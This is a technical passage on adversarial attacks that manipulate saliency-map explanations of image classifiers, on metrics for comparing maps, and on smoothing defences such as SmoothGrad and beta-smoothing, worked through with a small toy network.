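The simplest filter is an average over blocks. Dividing a 224 by 224 map into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels gives 196 blocks with 256 values each. If the noise in those values is independent, averaging them reduces its standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{256}$, or 16. Suppose the true derivative is 1 throughout a block and the noise at each pixel has a standard deviation of 2. Many single pixels then have the wrong sign, but the block's average stays close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.125.

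Real noise is rarely independent. If groups of four neighbouring pixels share the same error, a block holds only 64 independent values, and averaging shrinks the noise eightfold. Errors that alternate regularly between neighbours cancel almost exactly. The averaging has to come before taking absolute values, because errors of opposite sign can't cancel afterwards. However, genuine derivatives of opposite sign, such as those on the two sides of an outline, cancel too.

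No amount of averaging within the block reduces a coordinated shift. If a perturbation lowers every derivative in the block by 0.5, the average also falls by 0.5, which is four times the noise that remains after averaging. In the four-pixel network, the map flips from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 1), and after averaging over each pair it still flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Averaging over all four pixels stops the change, but only because it reduces the map to a single value of 0.5, which no longer shows which pixels matter.

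Ghorbani and colleagues found that changing pixels by a fixed amount with random signs disturbed small areas of the saliency map without substantially altering its overall shape. Stability under random changes is therefore weak evidence of stability under attack, because an attacker can choose the signs so that a whole region of the map changes together.

Coarser maps can also hide what the network does. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trace noisy gradients to the sharp transitions of ReLU networks, which sometimes rely on individual pixels for their predictions. They argue that methods such as Grad-CAM produce smoother maps by in effect explaining a smoother substitute for the network, and they call the resulting loss of faithfulness an "explanation gap". If one pixel in a block of 256 has a derivative of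 10 and the rest have zero, the average is about 0.04, so the one pixel on which the score depends would be nearly invisible on a map of block averages.

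## Testing a map with adversarial perturbations

A map attack can test a saliency map's stability. If the search for a perturbation succeeds, the map is unstable, but a failed search is inconclusive because a longer or better search might have succeeded. An attack therefore gives only a lower bound on how much the map can change.

### The search for a perturbation

For a map $I$ and a size limit $\epsilon$, Ghorbani and colleagues pose the problem as

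$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \text{class}(x+\delta) = \text{class}(x)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two maps are. They compare maps only after rescaling them, so an attack can't succeed merely by making the whole map brighter. They tried three versions of $D$:

| Attack | What it tries to do |
|---|---|
| Top-k | lower the total score of the $k$ pixels that ranked highest in the original map |
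| Mass-centre | move the map's centre of mass (the average pixel position, weighted by score) as far as possible |
| Targeted | raise the total score of a region chosen in advance |

All three use the same procedure. At each step, the attacker moves every pixel value by half a grey level in the direction that increases $D$, then clips the result to the size limit. After 300 steps, the attacker keeps the image with the largest $D$ among those that still have the original class. A pixel can reach the 8-level limit in 16 steps, so most of the 300 steps are left for refining the pattern of changes.

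Dombrowski and colleagues set a more ambitious goal, which was to reproduce a complete map of the attacker's choice. They used gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h(x+\delta) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\, \|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the map, $h^t$ is the target map and $g$ is the vector of outputs for all classes. The weight $\gamma$ sets how strongly the search holds the outputs in place. This is stricter than keeping the predicted class, because it also discourages changes in the network's confidence. However, the loss has no term for the size of $\delta$. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the pixel values legal and checked afterwards that the images still looked alike.

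### A smooth stand-in for the ReLU network

Both searches need to know how the map responds to each pixel, which means differentiating a map that already consists of derivatives. For the plain gradient, the first term of the loss above has the derivative

$$\nabla_x \|\nabla S(x) - h^t\|^2 = 2\,H(x)\,\big(\nabla S(x) - h^t\big)$$

As explained in the previous section, the Hessian $H$ is zero inside each linear region of a ReLU network. This makes the whole expression zero, so the attacker has no direction to search in. Both groups therefore replaced the ReLUs with softplus units during the search, then tested the finished image on the original ReLU network.

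In the four-pixel network with ReLUs, a top-2 attack on (0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.50) gets a derivative of zero for every pixel. With softplus units and $\beta = 100$, the derivatives are about (−20, −20, 20, 20), so the attack darkens the left pair and brightens the right. The left pair's sum starts 0.010 above the right pair's, and one step of half a grey level per pixel reduces the difference to 0.002. After a second step, the right pair's sum is larger by 0.006, and the original network's map has flipped from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 1).

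The attack's success depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 10{,}000$, the derivative at this image is so small that 32-bit arithmetic would round it to zero, and the attack would fail even though the map is just as fragile. At $\beta = 10$, the stand-in's map is nearly even across the four pixels, so it approximates the map under attack poorly. If an attack on a ReLU network fails, researchers should try other values of $\beta$ before calling the map stable.

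The search also takes far more computation than producing the map it attacks. Ghorbani and colleagues used 100 points on the line for integrated gradients, so a 300-step search must differentiate 30,000 gradients for one image.

### The experiments of 2019

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs on SqueezeNet, a compact pre-trained classifier. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The predicted label never changed, and the network's confidence changed little.

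As a baseline, they shifted every pixel up or down at random by the full limit. At 8 grey levels, the map's top 1,000 pixels before and after the shift overlapped by less than 30% on average for all three methods. Two unrelated sets of 1,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 image would share about 2%, so the maps were still clearly related. Their overall shape also hardly changed.

The top-k and mass-centre attacks reduced the overlap and the rank correlation much more than random sign perturbations did. The two attacks had similar effects on these measures, but the mass-centre attack changed the appearance of the maps more. In one targeted attack, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, while the map's focus moved to a cloud above the truck. Ghorbani and colleagues report targeted attacks only through examples, because each image needs its own target region.

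Integrated gradients were the hardest to attack. Averaging gradients over 100 points may help. Multiplying by the difference between image and baseline may also help, because a perturbation of 8 grey levels barely changes that difference. The multiplication can't be the whole reason, because DeepLIFT also uses the difference and was easier to attack. If the multiplication does help, it makes the map more stable but not more faithful to the network.

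Dombrowski and colleagues attacked VGG-16, using 100 random ImageNet images for each of six methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP with the $z^+$ rule, and pattern attribution, which multiplies the weights by learned patterns during the backward pass. For each image, they used the map of a second random image as the target and optimized the perturbation for a few thousand steps. In one example, the map of a perturbed dog photograph resembled the map of a cat photograph. In another, the target was an image of a sentence stating that the explanation had been manipulated.

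All six methods produced maps that closely matched their targets. No classification changed, and the median change in the output vector was about 0.001. Dombrowski and colleagues got comparable results with three other architectures and on CIFAR-10. The attack also worked on guided backpropagation and $z^+$ maps, which barely depend on the class, so insensitivity to the class does not protect a map from manipulation.

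These two papers are still the standard references, but later summaries can overstate their findings. Sarpong and Commey list Grad-CAM among the methods the two papers attacked, although neither paper's main experiments include it. They also write that an attacker can make the change in the map arbitrarily large, which is false for a fixed ReLU network because it has finitely many linear regions and therefore finitely many plain gradients.

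### Attacks with less access

Both 2019 attacks need the network's parameters. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) removed this requirement. Its attacker submits images to a service and gets back the class outputs and the saliency map, as a user of a diagnostic tool might.

The attacker samples many random perturbations around the current image, computes a loss much like that of Dombrowski and colleagues for each, and combines the results into an estimated direction:

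$$\nabla_x J \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} f(z_k)\, \frac{z_k - x}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $z_k$ is a perturbed image, $f(z_k)$ is its loss and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Perturbations with a high loss contribute most to the sum, so moving in the opposite direction lowers the loss. This is an evolution strategy, a search method that repeatedly samples around its best guess so far. It doesn't need a smooth approximation, because the samples cross the boundaries between linear regions.

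Vitrack Tamam and colleagues tested five methods on 100 pairs of images for each combination of network and dataset, allowing 50,000 queries per attack. They report that the attack could steer the maps towards the targets with changes people would usually not notice. At the earlier estimate of at most 50 milliseconds per map, 50,000 queries would take up to 42 minutes. A service could limit queries or withhold the map, but withholding it defeats the purpose of offering an explanation.

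Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, reduced the attack to a single step without any search. Suppose the network's first choice for a photograph is "dog" and its second is "cat". The attacker takes the image that the network most confidently calls "cat", finds the pixel values that score highest in its map, and blends those values into the dog photograph:

$$\hat{x}_i = (1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,\bar{x}_i$$

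Here $\bar{x}$ is the cat image, and all other values are unchanged. Pesce and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.03 to 0.15. No pixel value can change by more than $255\alpha$ grey levels, so $\alpha = 0.03$ stays within the running limit of 8 levels, while $\alpha = 0.15$ allows changes of up to 38.

The experiments covered the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several references. The networks were an 18-layer ResNet and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and uses attention weights to combine information between them. For every method, the attack changed the maps much more than Gaussian noise did at the same $\alpha$. It was more effective on the transformer, so replacing convolutions with attention does not by itself protect the maps.

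It is harder to tell how far the maps were rearranged. Pesce and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the map and divide by the total of the original map. If every derivative doubles, this measure equals 100%, although the map looks identical after scaling for display.

### Vision-language models

Attacks on vision-language models, which process images together with text, are newer. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) attacks CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors and matches them by similarity. The maps it targets score each image patch by its similarity to a text such as "bench", so they are not gradient maps. But the attack needs gradients to repeatedly adjust the pixels so that some patches resemble a different text, such as "ground", while the overall label stays the same.

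They report the intersection over union of the top patches before and after the attack, which is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If this ratio is $J$, the top-k overlap is $2J/(1+J)$.

| Dataset | Intersection over union | Approximate top-k overlap |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45–0.55 | 62–71% |
| MS-COCO | 0.56–0.61 | 71–76% |
| Flickr30k | 0.73–0.87 | 84–93% |

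The ranges cover three sizes of CLIP, and no probability changed by more than 0.004 on average. The maps changed moderately, and on Flickr30k most of the top patches stayed in place. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that an attacker can manipulate the maps arbitrarily.

Babadi and Karimipour also removed parts of their loss to test which ones matter. The complete loss gave a ratio of 0.79, and the term meant to change the map gave 0.82 on its own. The version without this term gave 0.72, the largest change of the three, yet Babadi and Karimipour conclude that this term drives the manipulation. The result may be due to a second term, still included in that version, that pulls patches towards the target text. The experiment gives some evidence that patch maps can change while predictions stay the same, but without a random-noise baseline it's unclear how much of the change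 is due to the attack.

### Four ways to compare two maps

Top-k overlap compares only the highest-scored pixels, which suits a reader who looks only at the bright areas. Rank correlation compares the order of all the pixels. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks, while Kendall's counts how many pairs of pixels keep their order. The shift of the centre of mass measures how far the map moves across the image. The angle between two maps, taken as vectors $a$ and $b$, uses the scores themselves:

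$$\cos\theta = \frac{a^\top b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

*Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses this cosine alongside top-k overlap and Kendall's correlation. Scaling a map up or down does not change the angle, so the cosine avoids the problem with doubled derivatives.

The measures can disagree sharply. In the previous section's example with softplus units ($\beta = 10$), a small change to the image turned the four-pixel map from (0.52, 0.52, 0.48, 0.48) into (0.43, 0.43, 0.57, 0.57). The top-2 overlap is zero and the rank correlation is −1, the worst possible values, but the angle is only 11 degrees. The order of the pixels reversed, but the original scores were so close that their order meant little.

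Ghorbani and colleagues used three measures of how much a map had changed: overlap, rank correlation and centre shift. Centre shift agreed best with their own impression of the change, but it can miss symmetric changes. If the bright pixels move from the middle of the map to two opposite corners, the centre of mass stays where it was.

### When a map moves by one pixel

Suppose a map of 10 by 10 pixels has one bright column and zeros elsewhere, as it might if the network relied on a vertical edge. One perturbation moves the bright column from position 5 to position 6. Another moves it from position 1 to position 10.

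| Measure | Column 5 to 6 | Column 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-10 overlap | 0 | 0 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Angle | 90° | 90° |
| Shift of the centre of mass | 1 pixel | 9 pixels |
| Top-10 overlap with a tolerance of one pixel | 1 | 0 |

A person would say the first map hardly changed, because it still marks the same edge. Overlap, rank correlation and angle do not distinguish the two cases because they compare each pixel only with the pixel at the same position.

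Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that this makes maps seem more fragile than they are, and that under top-k overlap random noise can look as strong as a deliberate attack. Their correction, called LENS (locality-sensitive), counts near misses. Let $S_k$ be the top $k$ pixels of the original map, $T_k$ those of the new map, and $N_w(\cdot)$ a set enlarged to include every pixel within $w$ rows and columns of one of its members. The two LENS scores are

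$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S_k \cap N_w(T_k)|}{k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|N_w(S_k) \cap T_k|}{k}$$

Precision is the share of the original top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby, and recall is the share of new top pixels that have an original one nearby. With $w = 0$, both equal the ordinary overlap.

For one photograph of a flower, a top-k attack on integrated gradients reduced the ordinary overlap to 0.14. With a tolerance of two pixels, recall was 0.40 and precision 0.62. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, datasets of small grey images of handwritten digits and clothing, the ordinary overlap was near 40%, while precision with a tolerance of one pixel was above 90%. Many of these attacks evidently moved the top pixels only slightly.

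But the correction makes any two maps agree if the tolerance is wide enough. The table shows the overlap expected by chance between two unrelated sets of 1,000 pixels scattered over a 224 by 224 image.

| Tolerance $w$ | Window | Expected overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 by 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 3 by 3 | 17% |
| 2 | 5 by 5 | 40% |
| 3 | 7 by 7 | 63% |

Kamath and colleagues used $w = 3$ and $k = 1{,}000$ for a comparison on ImageNet, so part of the improvement they found may be due to chance. On the 28 by 28 digits, with $k = 100$, a tolerance of one pixel raises the chance level from 13% to about 71%. A score above 90% is still well above chance, so the correction is informative, but the gain is smaller than it looks. Real top pixels tend to cluster, so their windows overlap, which lowers the chance level.

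Kamath and colleagues also propose choosing top pixels that lie apart from one another, so that one small cluster can't fill all $k$ places. A simpler measure of theirs is the rank correlation between the two maps after each is averaged over small windows. For any measure, a tester needs its value for two unrelated maps and for a random-sign perturbation of the same size as the attack. Without these baselines, the tester can't tell whether an overlap of 30% is due to the attack or to ordinary noise.

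### When the prediction changes

The second requirement in the first section was that a map should change when the decision does. A converse test checks this by using a prediction attack instead of a map attack.

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, ran three prediction attacks against VGG-16 on ImageNet images. For every existing saliency method they tried, the map of the new class looked the same as the map of the original class on the clean image. The map still finds the object, but they rejected the argument that this is a strength, because they held that a map should reflect the network's actual decision.

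An unchanged map does not always mean that the method has failed, because the two classes may depend on mostly the same pixels. Suppose that the four-pixel network has a rival class with score

$$T = x_1 + x_2 + 0.2\,x_4 - 0.105$$

At the original image, $S$ is 1.01 and $T$ is 1.005. Lowering $x_3$ and raising $x_4$ by 0.03 each, just under 8 grey levels, leaves $S$ at 1.01 and raises $T$ to 1.011, so the prediction changes. The map of the predicted class was (1, 1, 0, 0) and is now (1, 1, 0, 0.2), which differs by an angle of 8 degrees. Both maps are correct, but a viewer would hardly see a difference between them. The gradient of $T - S$ is (0, 0, 0, 0.2), which marks only $x_4$, the pixel whose change switched the prediction.

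Gu and Tresp's remedy uses the same idea. They compute guided backpropagation maps for two classes, scale each colour channel by its total, subtract one map from the other and keep the positive part. The resulting maps did change under attack. In an image of a sheepdog, the highlighted area moved from the head to the background and other parts of the body. When Gu and Tresp altered the pixels ranked highest in these maps, the network recovered more of its accuracy than when they used the other methods' maps, which suggests that those pixels were involved in the error.

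They also found that guided maps of two classes present in the same photograph marked almost the same pixels, but their values could differ considerably in average size. Scaling the maps for display removes this difference. The difference might show which class reacts more strongly overall, but not where in the image the evidence for each class lies.

Other evidence suggests that plain gradient maps change enough to reveal an attack. Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, trained a small network for each digit in MNIST to compress and reconstruct the gradient maps of clean images. They expected these networks to reconstruct unusual maps badly, so they treated a large reconstruction error as a sign of attack. They measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that a random attacked image gets a larger error than a random clean one,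 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Prediction attack, limit of 0.1 of the pixel range | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.958 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.994 |
| Momentum iterative method | 0.994 |

The last two attacks take several small steps instead of one large one. Even at half the size limit, the average AUC stayed above 0.95 for all three attacks.

These results contradict Gu and Tresp less directly than they seem to, because Ko and Lim's detector compares the map with clean maps of the newly predicted class. If an attack makes the network read a 3 as an 8 but leaves the map unchanged, the detector could still flag the map as unusual for an 8. Ko and Lim's example maps do differ noticeably, but digits on a blank background are far simpler than photographs, and the limit of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels. The attacks they tested also weren't designed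 to keep the maps looking normal, though the map attacks above show that this is possible when the prediction stays the same.

Babadi and Karimipour included prediction attacks on CLIP as a comparison. The attacks greatly changed the top patches for a fixed text, with an intersection over union between 0.06 and 0.38. But they could change each pixel by up to 128 grey levels, half the full range, so the result is little evidence about the effect of small perturbations.

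Attention rollout, a method for mapping vision transformers, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how information flows from the patches to the output. The resulting map does not depend on the target class, as *Protego* (2025) notes, although a variant that includes gradients is class-specific. An attack can change a rollout map by altering the attention weights, but the map cannot show why the network chose "cat" over "dog".

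The converse test also needs a control, which is a perturbation of the same size that leaves the predicted class unchanged. Plain gradient maps can change considerably even under random sign perturbations, so a change during a prediction attack may be unrelated to the new decision. The map responds to the decision only if it changes clearly more when the class changes than it does under the control.

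### Is the network or the method at fault?

As the first section explained, Ghorbani and colleagues hold that a changed map correctly reports a fragile network. If so, an attack on a map tests the network and can't show which saliency method is better. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to separate the two by choosing the nearby images differently. They count an image $\tilde{x}$ as similar to $x$ only if the network gives the predicted class $y$ a similar score:

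$$|S_y(x) - S_y(\tilde{x})| \le t, \qquad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average Euclidean distance between the map of $x$ and the maps of such images. A lower value means a more robust method.

Kiourti and colleagues produce these images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images from random numbers and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They use about 1,500 copies of a single image as the real images, instead of the usual large dataset, so the generator learns to make close variants of that image. They also add loss terms for the score and the predicted class. Each image needs its own GAN, which takes about 46 seconds to train for a CIFAR-10 image and 3 minutes for a chest X-ray.

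They argue that adding noise is a poor substitute. In their example, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per value made the network misclassify about half of the images, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%.

For each of three datasets, they trained one network properly and another for only one or two passes through the training data. The second network's accuracy was about 69% instead of 99% on MNIST, 57% instead of 84% on CIFAR-10, and 77% instead of 95% on chest X-rays. They reason that a measure of the saliency method alone should rank the methods in the same order on both networks.

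OSR gave the same ranking each time, but the ranking changed under an older sensitivity measure, which compares maps of nearby training images. Under that measure, integrated gradients ranked last on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the badly trained one. On the X-ray networks, guided backpropagation dropped from third to last.

A constant ranking is weak evidence that OSR measures what it should. OSR may partly be ranking the methods by the typical size of their scores, because Kiourti and colleagues do not say that they scaled the maps before computing distances. Ranking by size might also give the same order on both networks. The four-pixel network gives the images (0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.50) and (0.495, 0.505, 0.505, 0.505) the same score, but their maps are opposite. The distance between the two maps is 2 for the plain gradient and 1.01 for gradient times input. OSR would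 rate gradient times input as about twice as robust, although under both methods the map moves entirely from one pair of pixels to the other.

The same example undermines the main idea behind OSR. The two images have exactly equal scores, so they count as similar, yet the network's sensitivity differs between them. OSR would penalize the plain gradient for correctly showing this difference. Attacks on maps already tended to keep the outputs steady, and Dombrowski and colleagues even included the outputs in their loss, so controlling the score does not remove the network's influence.

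The way Kiourti and colleagues carried out the test also has problems. They allow the score to differ by up to 5. If the other scores stay the same, a drop of 5 divides the odds of the predicted class by about 148, which can reduce a probability of 0.993 to 0.5. It's hard to say that the network responds similarly to two such images. The loss term as printed also pushes the scores apart instead of keeping them close, because it penalises an image whose score is unchanged but not one whose score has fallen by 5 or more. The generated images they show do stay within the limit, so the formula may be a misprint, or the other loss terms may have held the scores together.

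Kiourti and colleagues want a measure that doesn't depend on how well a network resists adversarial attacks, but they compared networks with different amounts of ordinary training. Including networks trained to resist attacks would have made the comparison more direct, but they included none. OSR is also an average over generated images, so it doesn't measure what a deliberate attacker could achieve.

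Their results on fidelity may be more useful than the ranking itself, because they show that choosing a method by robustness alone would have favoured one of the least faithful. They measured fidelity by how well the total score of a random set of pixels predicts the drop in the output when those pixels are replaced with a baseline value. Integrated gradients and gradient times input did well on this test but were among the less robust methods. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, was the second most robust but had the lowest fidelity.

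Whether the method is at fault depends on whether the user asked about sensitivity or removal, as distinguished in the first section. When the four-pixel image changes from (0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.50) to (0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.51), the gradient map reverses. The reversed map is right about sensitivity, and the network is unstable.

For a user who asks what would happen without each pair, though, the reversed gradient map is misleading. Painting the left pair black lowers the score by 0.01 in the first image and not at all in the second. Painting the right pair black doesn't lower it in the first image and lowers it by 0.03 in the second. The network can do almost equally well without either pair in both images, so in this respect it has hardly changed. The user has to keep the effects in units of the score to see this, because the removal map reverses too if the effects in each image are scaled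 so that the largest is 1, as software does for display.

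## Smoothing the map, and what smoothing can guarantee

The plain gradient describes the network at a single image, which is why a change of 0.01 per pixel could reverse the four-pixel map. Averaging gradients over many nearby images gives a steadier map. Rounding off the network's ReLUs has a similar effect and needs only one pass. Adding noise also makes it possible to prove limits on how far some maps can change.

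### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed a procedure of the same name:

1. Add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Compute the plain gradient of the class score for this noisy copy.
3. Repeat with fresh noise until there are $n$ gradients.
4. Average them pixel by pixel, and take absolute values only afterwards.

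$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla S(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Smilkov and colleagues motivated the method by following one pixel's derivatives along a short line from a photograph to a slightly noisy copy. The two images looked identical and the network classified every image on the line correctly, yet the derivatives fluctuated strongly. The researchers concluded that a local average would be more meaningful than the gradient at any single point. They acknowledged, however, that the scattered pixels in a plain gradient map might be central to the network's decision, in which case averaging would hide real information about it.

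In the four-pixel network, a noisy copy has the map (1, 1, 0, 0) if its left pair is brighter and (0, 0, 1, 1) if its right pair is. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise in the gap between the pairs' sums has a standard deviation of 0.2. For the image (0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.50), the gap is 0.01 and the left pair is brighter in 52% of copies, so the average map is (0.52, 0.52, 0.48, 0.48). After the shift of 0.01 per pixel, the gap is −0.03 and the left pair is brighter in only 44% of copies, so the average map becomes (0.44, 0.44, 0.56, 0.56). Each entry moves by 0.08, compared with 1 for the plain gradient.

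As with the softplus maps compared earlier, the top-2 overlap is zero although the angle between the two maps is small, here 9 degrees.

### Choosing the noise level and the number of copies

The noise level controls how much of the map survives the averaging.

| $\sigma$ | Original image | Changed image | Change per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| 0.01 | (0.69, 0.69, 0.31, 0.31) | (0.07, 0.07, 0.93, 0.93) | 0.62 |
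| 0.1 | (0.52, 0.52, 0.48, 0.48) | (0.44, 0.44, 0.56, 0.56) | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | (0.51, 0.51, 0.49, 0.49) | (0.47, 0.47, 0.53, 0.53) | 0.04 |

Doubling the noise from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the movement, but it also brings the map closer to one that is equally bright everywhere. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10–20% of the pixel range (26 to 51 grey levels) and say the best level depends on the image. They chose this range by visually inspecting maps from an Inception v3 network.

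Heavy noise also pushes pixel values out of the valid range. At $\sigma = 0.1$, half the noisy copies of a pure white pixel are brighter than white, while a mid-grey pixel almost never leaves the range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to such samples. It puts their share at about 12.6% and proposes adapting the sampling to avoid them.

In the four-pixel network with $\sigma = 1$, the smoothed map is (0.50, 0.50, 0.26, 0.26) for the original image and (0.49, 0.49, 0.27, 0.27) for the changed one, so the left pair scores higher even when the right pair is brighter. This happens because $x_3 + x_4$ is negative in 24% of the noisy copies, which switches off $h_2$, something no real image can do.

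The number of copies affects only the accuracy of the average. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their maps beyond 50 copies, but a map's ranking of pixels can still change after the map looks stable. With 50 copies, the 52% share in the four-pixel example is typically off by 7 percentage points, and about a third of runs would rank the right-hand pair first. Reducing the error to 1 point takes 2,500 copies. A test that compares two SmoothGrad maps should therefore add the same noise to both images, so that the difference between the maps does not come from random sampling.

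Smilkov and colleagues also defined a version that averages squared derivatives, which measures how strongly the score reacts to a pixel in either direction. The signed average measures only a consistent effect, because opposite signs cancel. If a pixel's derivative is +1 in half the copies and −1 in the other half, the signed average is 0 and the squared average is 1.

Most of the original evidence for SmoothGrad is visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. In photographs with two objects, its maps for the two classes also seemed easier to tell apart. But a map's appearance is weak evidence of its accuracy, and SmoothGrad was the least faithful method in the comparison by Kiourti and colleagues.

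### Softening the ReLUs instead

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed β-smoothing, an alternative that needs less computation. It keeps the trained ReLU network for predictions but replaces every ReLU with a softplus unit when computing the map. Their curvature bound is proportional to $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ lowers the limit on how fast the map can change.

They proved that for a single unit, $g(x) = \mathrm{relu}(w^\top x)$, this is the same as SmoothGrad with an unlimited number of copies and a particular kind of noise:

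$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim p_\beta}\big[\nabla g(x - \varepsilon)\big] = \nabla g_{\beta/\|w\|}(x), \qquad p_\beta(\varepsilon) = \frac{\beta}{\left(e^{\beta\varepsilon/2} + e^{-\beta\varepsilon/2}\right)^2}$$

On the right, $g_{\beta/\|w\|}$ is the same unit with a softplus of sharpness $\beta/\|w\|$. Only noise along $w$ matters, since noise at right angles to $w$ does not change $w^\top x$. A ReLU's slope is 1 or 0, so its average over noisy copies of the input is the probability that the unit is active. For noise with density $p_\beta$, this probability exactly equals the softplus slope, which is an S-shaped curve. The density is close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about $1.74/\beta$.

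The result covers only one layer. For deeper networks, Dombrowski and colleagues observed only that both methods give visually similar, less noisy maps. Even within one layer, the match depends on the length of each unit's weight vector. In the four-pixel network, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ corresponds to a sharpness of 8.7 for $h_1$ and 12.3 for $h_2$, so no single $\beta$ reproduces its effect exactly. β-smoothing also leaves max-pooling unchanged, so its map can still jump when a different value in a pooling window becomes the largest, whereas SmoothGrad averages over those jumps.

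Dombrowski and colleagues found that a $\beta$ of around 1 works well in practice. With this value, the four-pixel network's map barely changes when the image shifts, going from (0.50, 0.50, 0.23, 0.23) to (0.49, 0.49, 0.24, 0.24). But the second map is misleading, because it still gives the left pair about twice as much importance even though the right pair now determines the real network's score. If the right pair stayed as it is, the left pair's sum would have to fall from 0.99 to below about 0.48 before the map favoured the right.

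Setting $\beta = 1$ smooths this network far too much. It corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 to 1.2, about the full range from black to white. If the pixels ran from 0 to 255, the gap of 0.01 would become 2.55, and the same $\beta$ would give (0.93, 0.93, 0.07, 0.07). A suitable $\beta$ depends on the typical size of the sums that enter the ReLUs, so a value that works for VGG-16 may not suit another network.

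### A map of a smoother network

The misleading map is the correct gradient of a different network, one with softplus units and $\beta = 1$. In that network, raising $x_1$ by 0.01 in the changed image raises the score by 0.0049, and raising $x_3$ by the same amount raises it by 0.0024. In the real network, raising $x_1$ by 0.01 leaves the score unchanged, and raising $x_3$ by 0.01 raises it by 0.01.

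SmoothGrad also describes a different network. The average of the gradients over all possible noisy copies is the gradient of the average score:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla S(x + \varepsilon)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\big[S(x + \varepsilon)\big]$$

For $\sigma = 0.1$, the four-pixel network's smoothed score is about 1.085 for the original image and 1.086 for the changed one, while the unsmoothed scores are 1.01 and 1.02. The smoothed score depends almost equally on both pairs, both before and after the shift.

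Whether this is a fault depends on whether the user is asking about sensitivity or removal. The smoothed map gives the wrong sensitivities for the deployed network at this image, but it may be the better guide to removal, since removing either pair alone has little effect. A simple check is to run the smoothed network on the image. If its class scores differ greatly from the deployed network's, its map is poor evidence about the deployed network's decision.

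### Attackers who know about the smoothing

Dombrowski and colleagues tested smoothing as a defence in two ways. They first computed smoothed maps for images they had manipulated to attack the unsmoothed maps. As they lowered $\beta$, the maps became less like the attacker's target and more like the original maps. This happened for all six methods they had attacked, and increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect.

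In the harder test, the attacker knew about the smoothing and optimised the image against the smoothed map. Dombrowski and colleagues ran 100 targeted attacks for each method. The smoothed maps resembled the targets much less than the unsmoothed maps did, and the perturbations were about as visible or slightly more visible. SmoothGrad with 10 copies protected the maps about as well as β-smoothing, but β-smoothing needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

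However, the attacks on β-smoothed maps mostly ran for fewer steps than those on unsmoothed maps, typically 500 instead of 1,500. Fewer steps may have been enough, since a smoother network may be easier to optimise, but a longer search could have come closer to the target map. The results also measure similarity to that target, and a map that fails to match it may still have moved far from the original.

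Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, measured how much of the original map remained after an attack. They averaged the maps of noisy images drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 0.5 around the image, and attacked the averaged maps directly. The table shows their results for an ordinary 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

| Map | Top-k overlap | with smoothing | Kendall's correlation | with smoothing |
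|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

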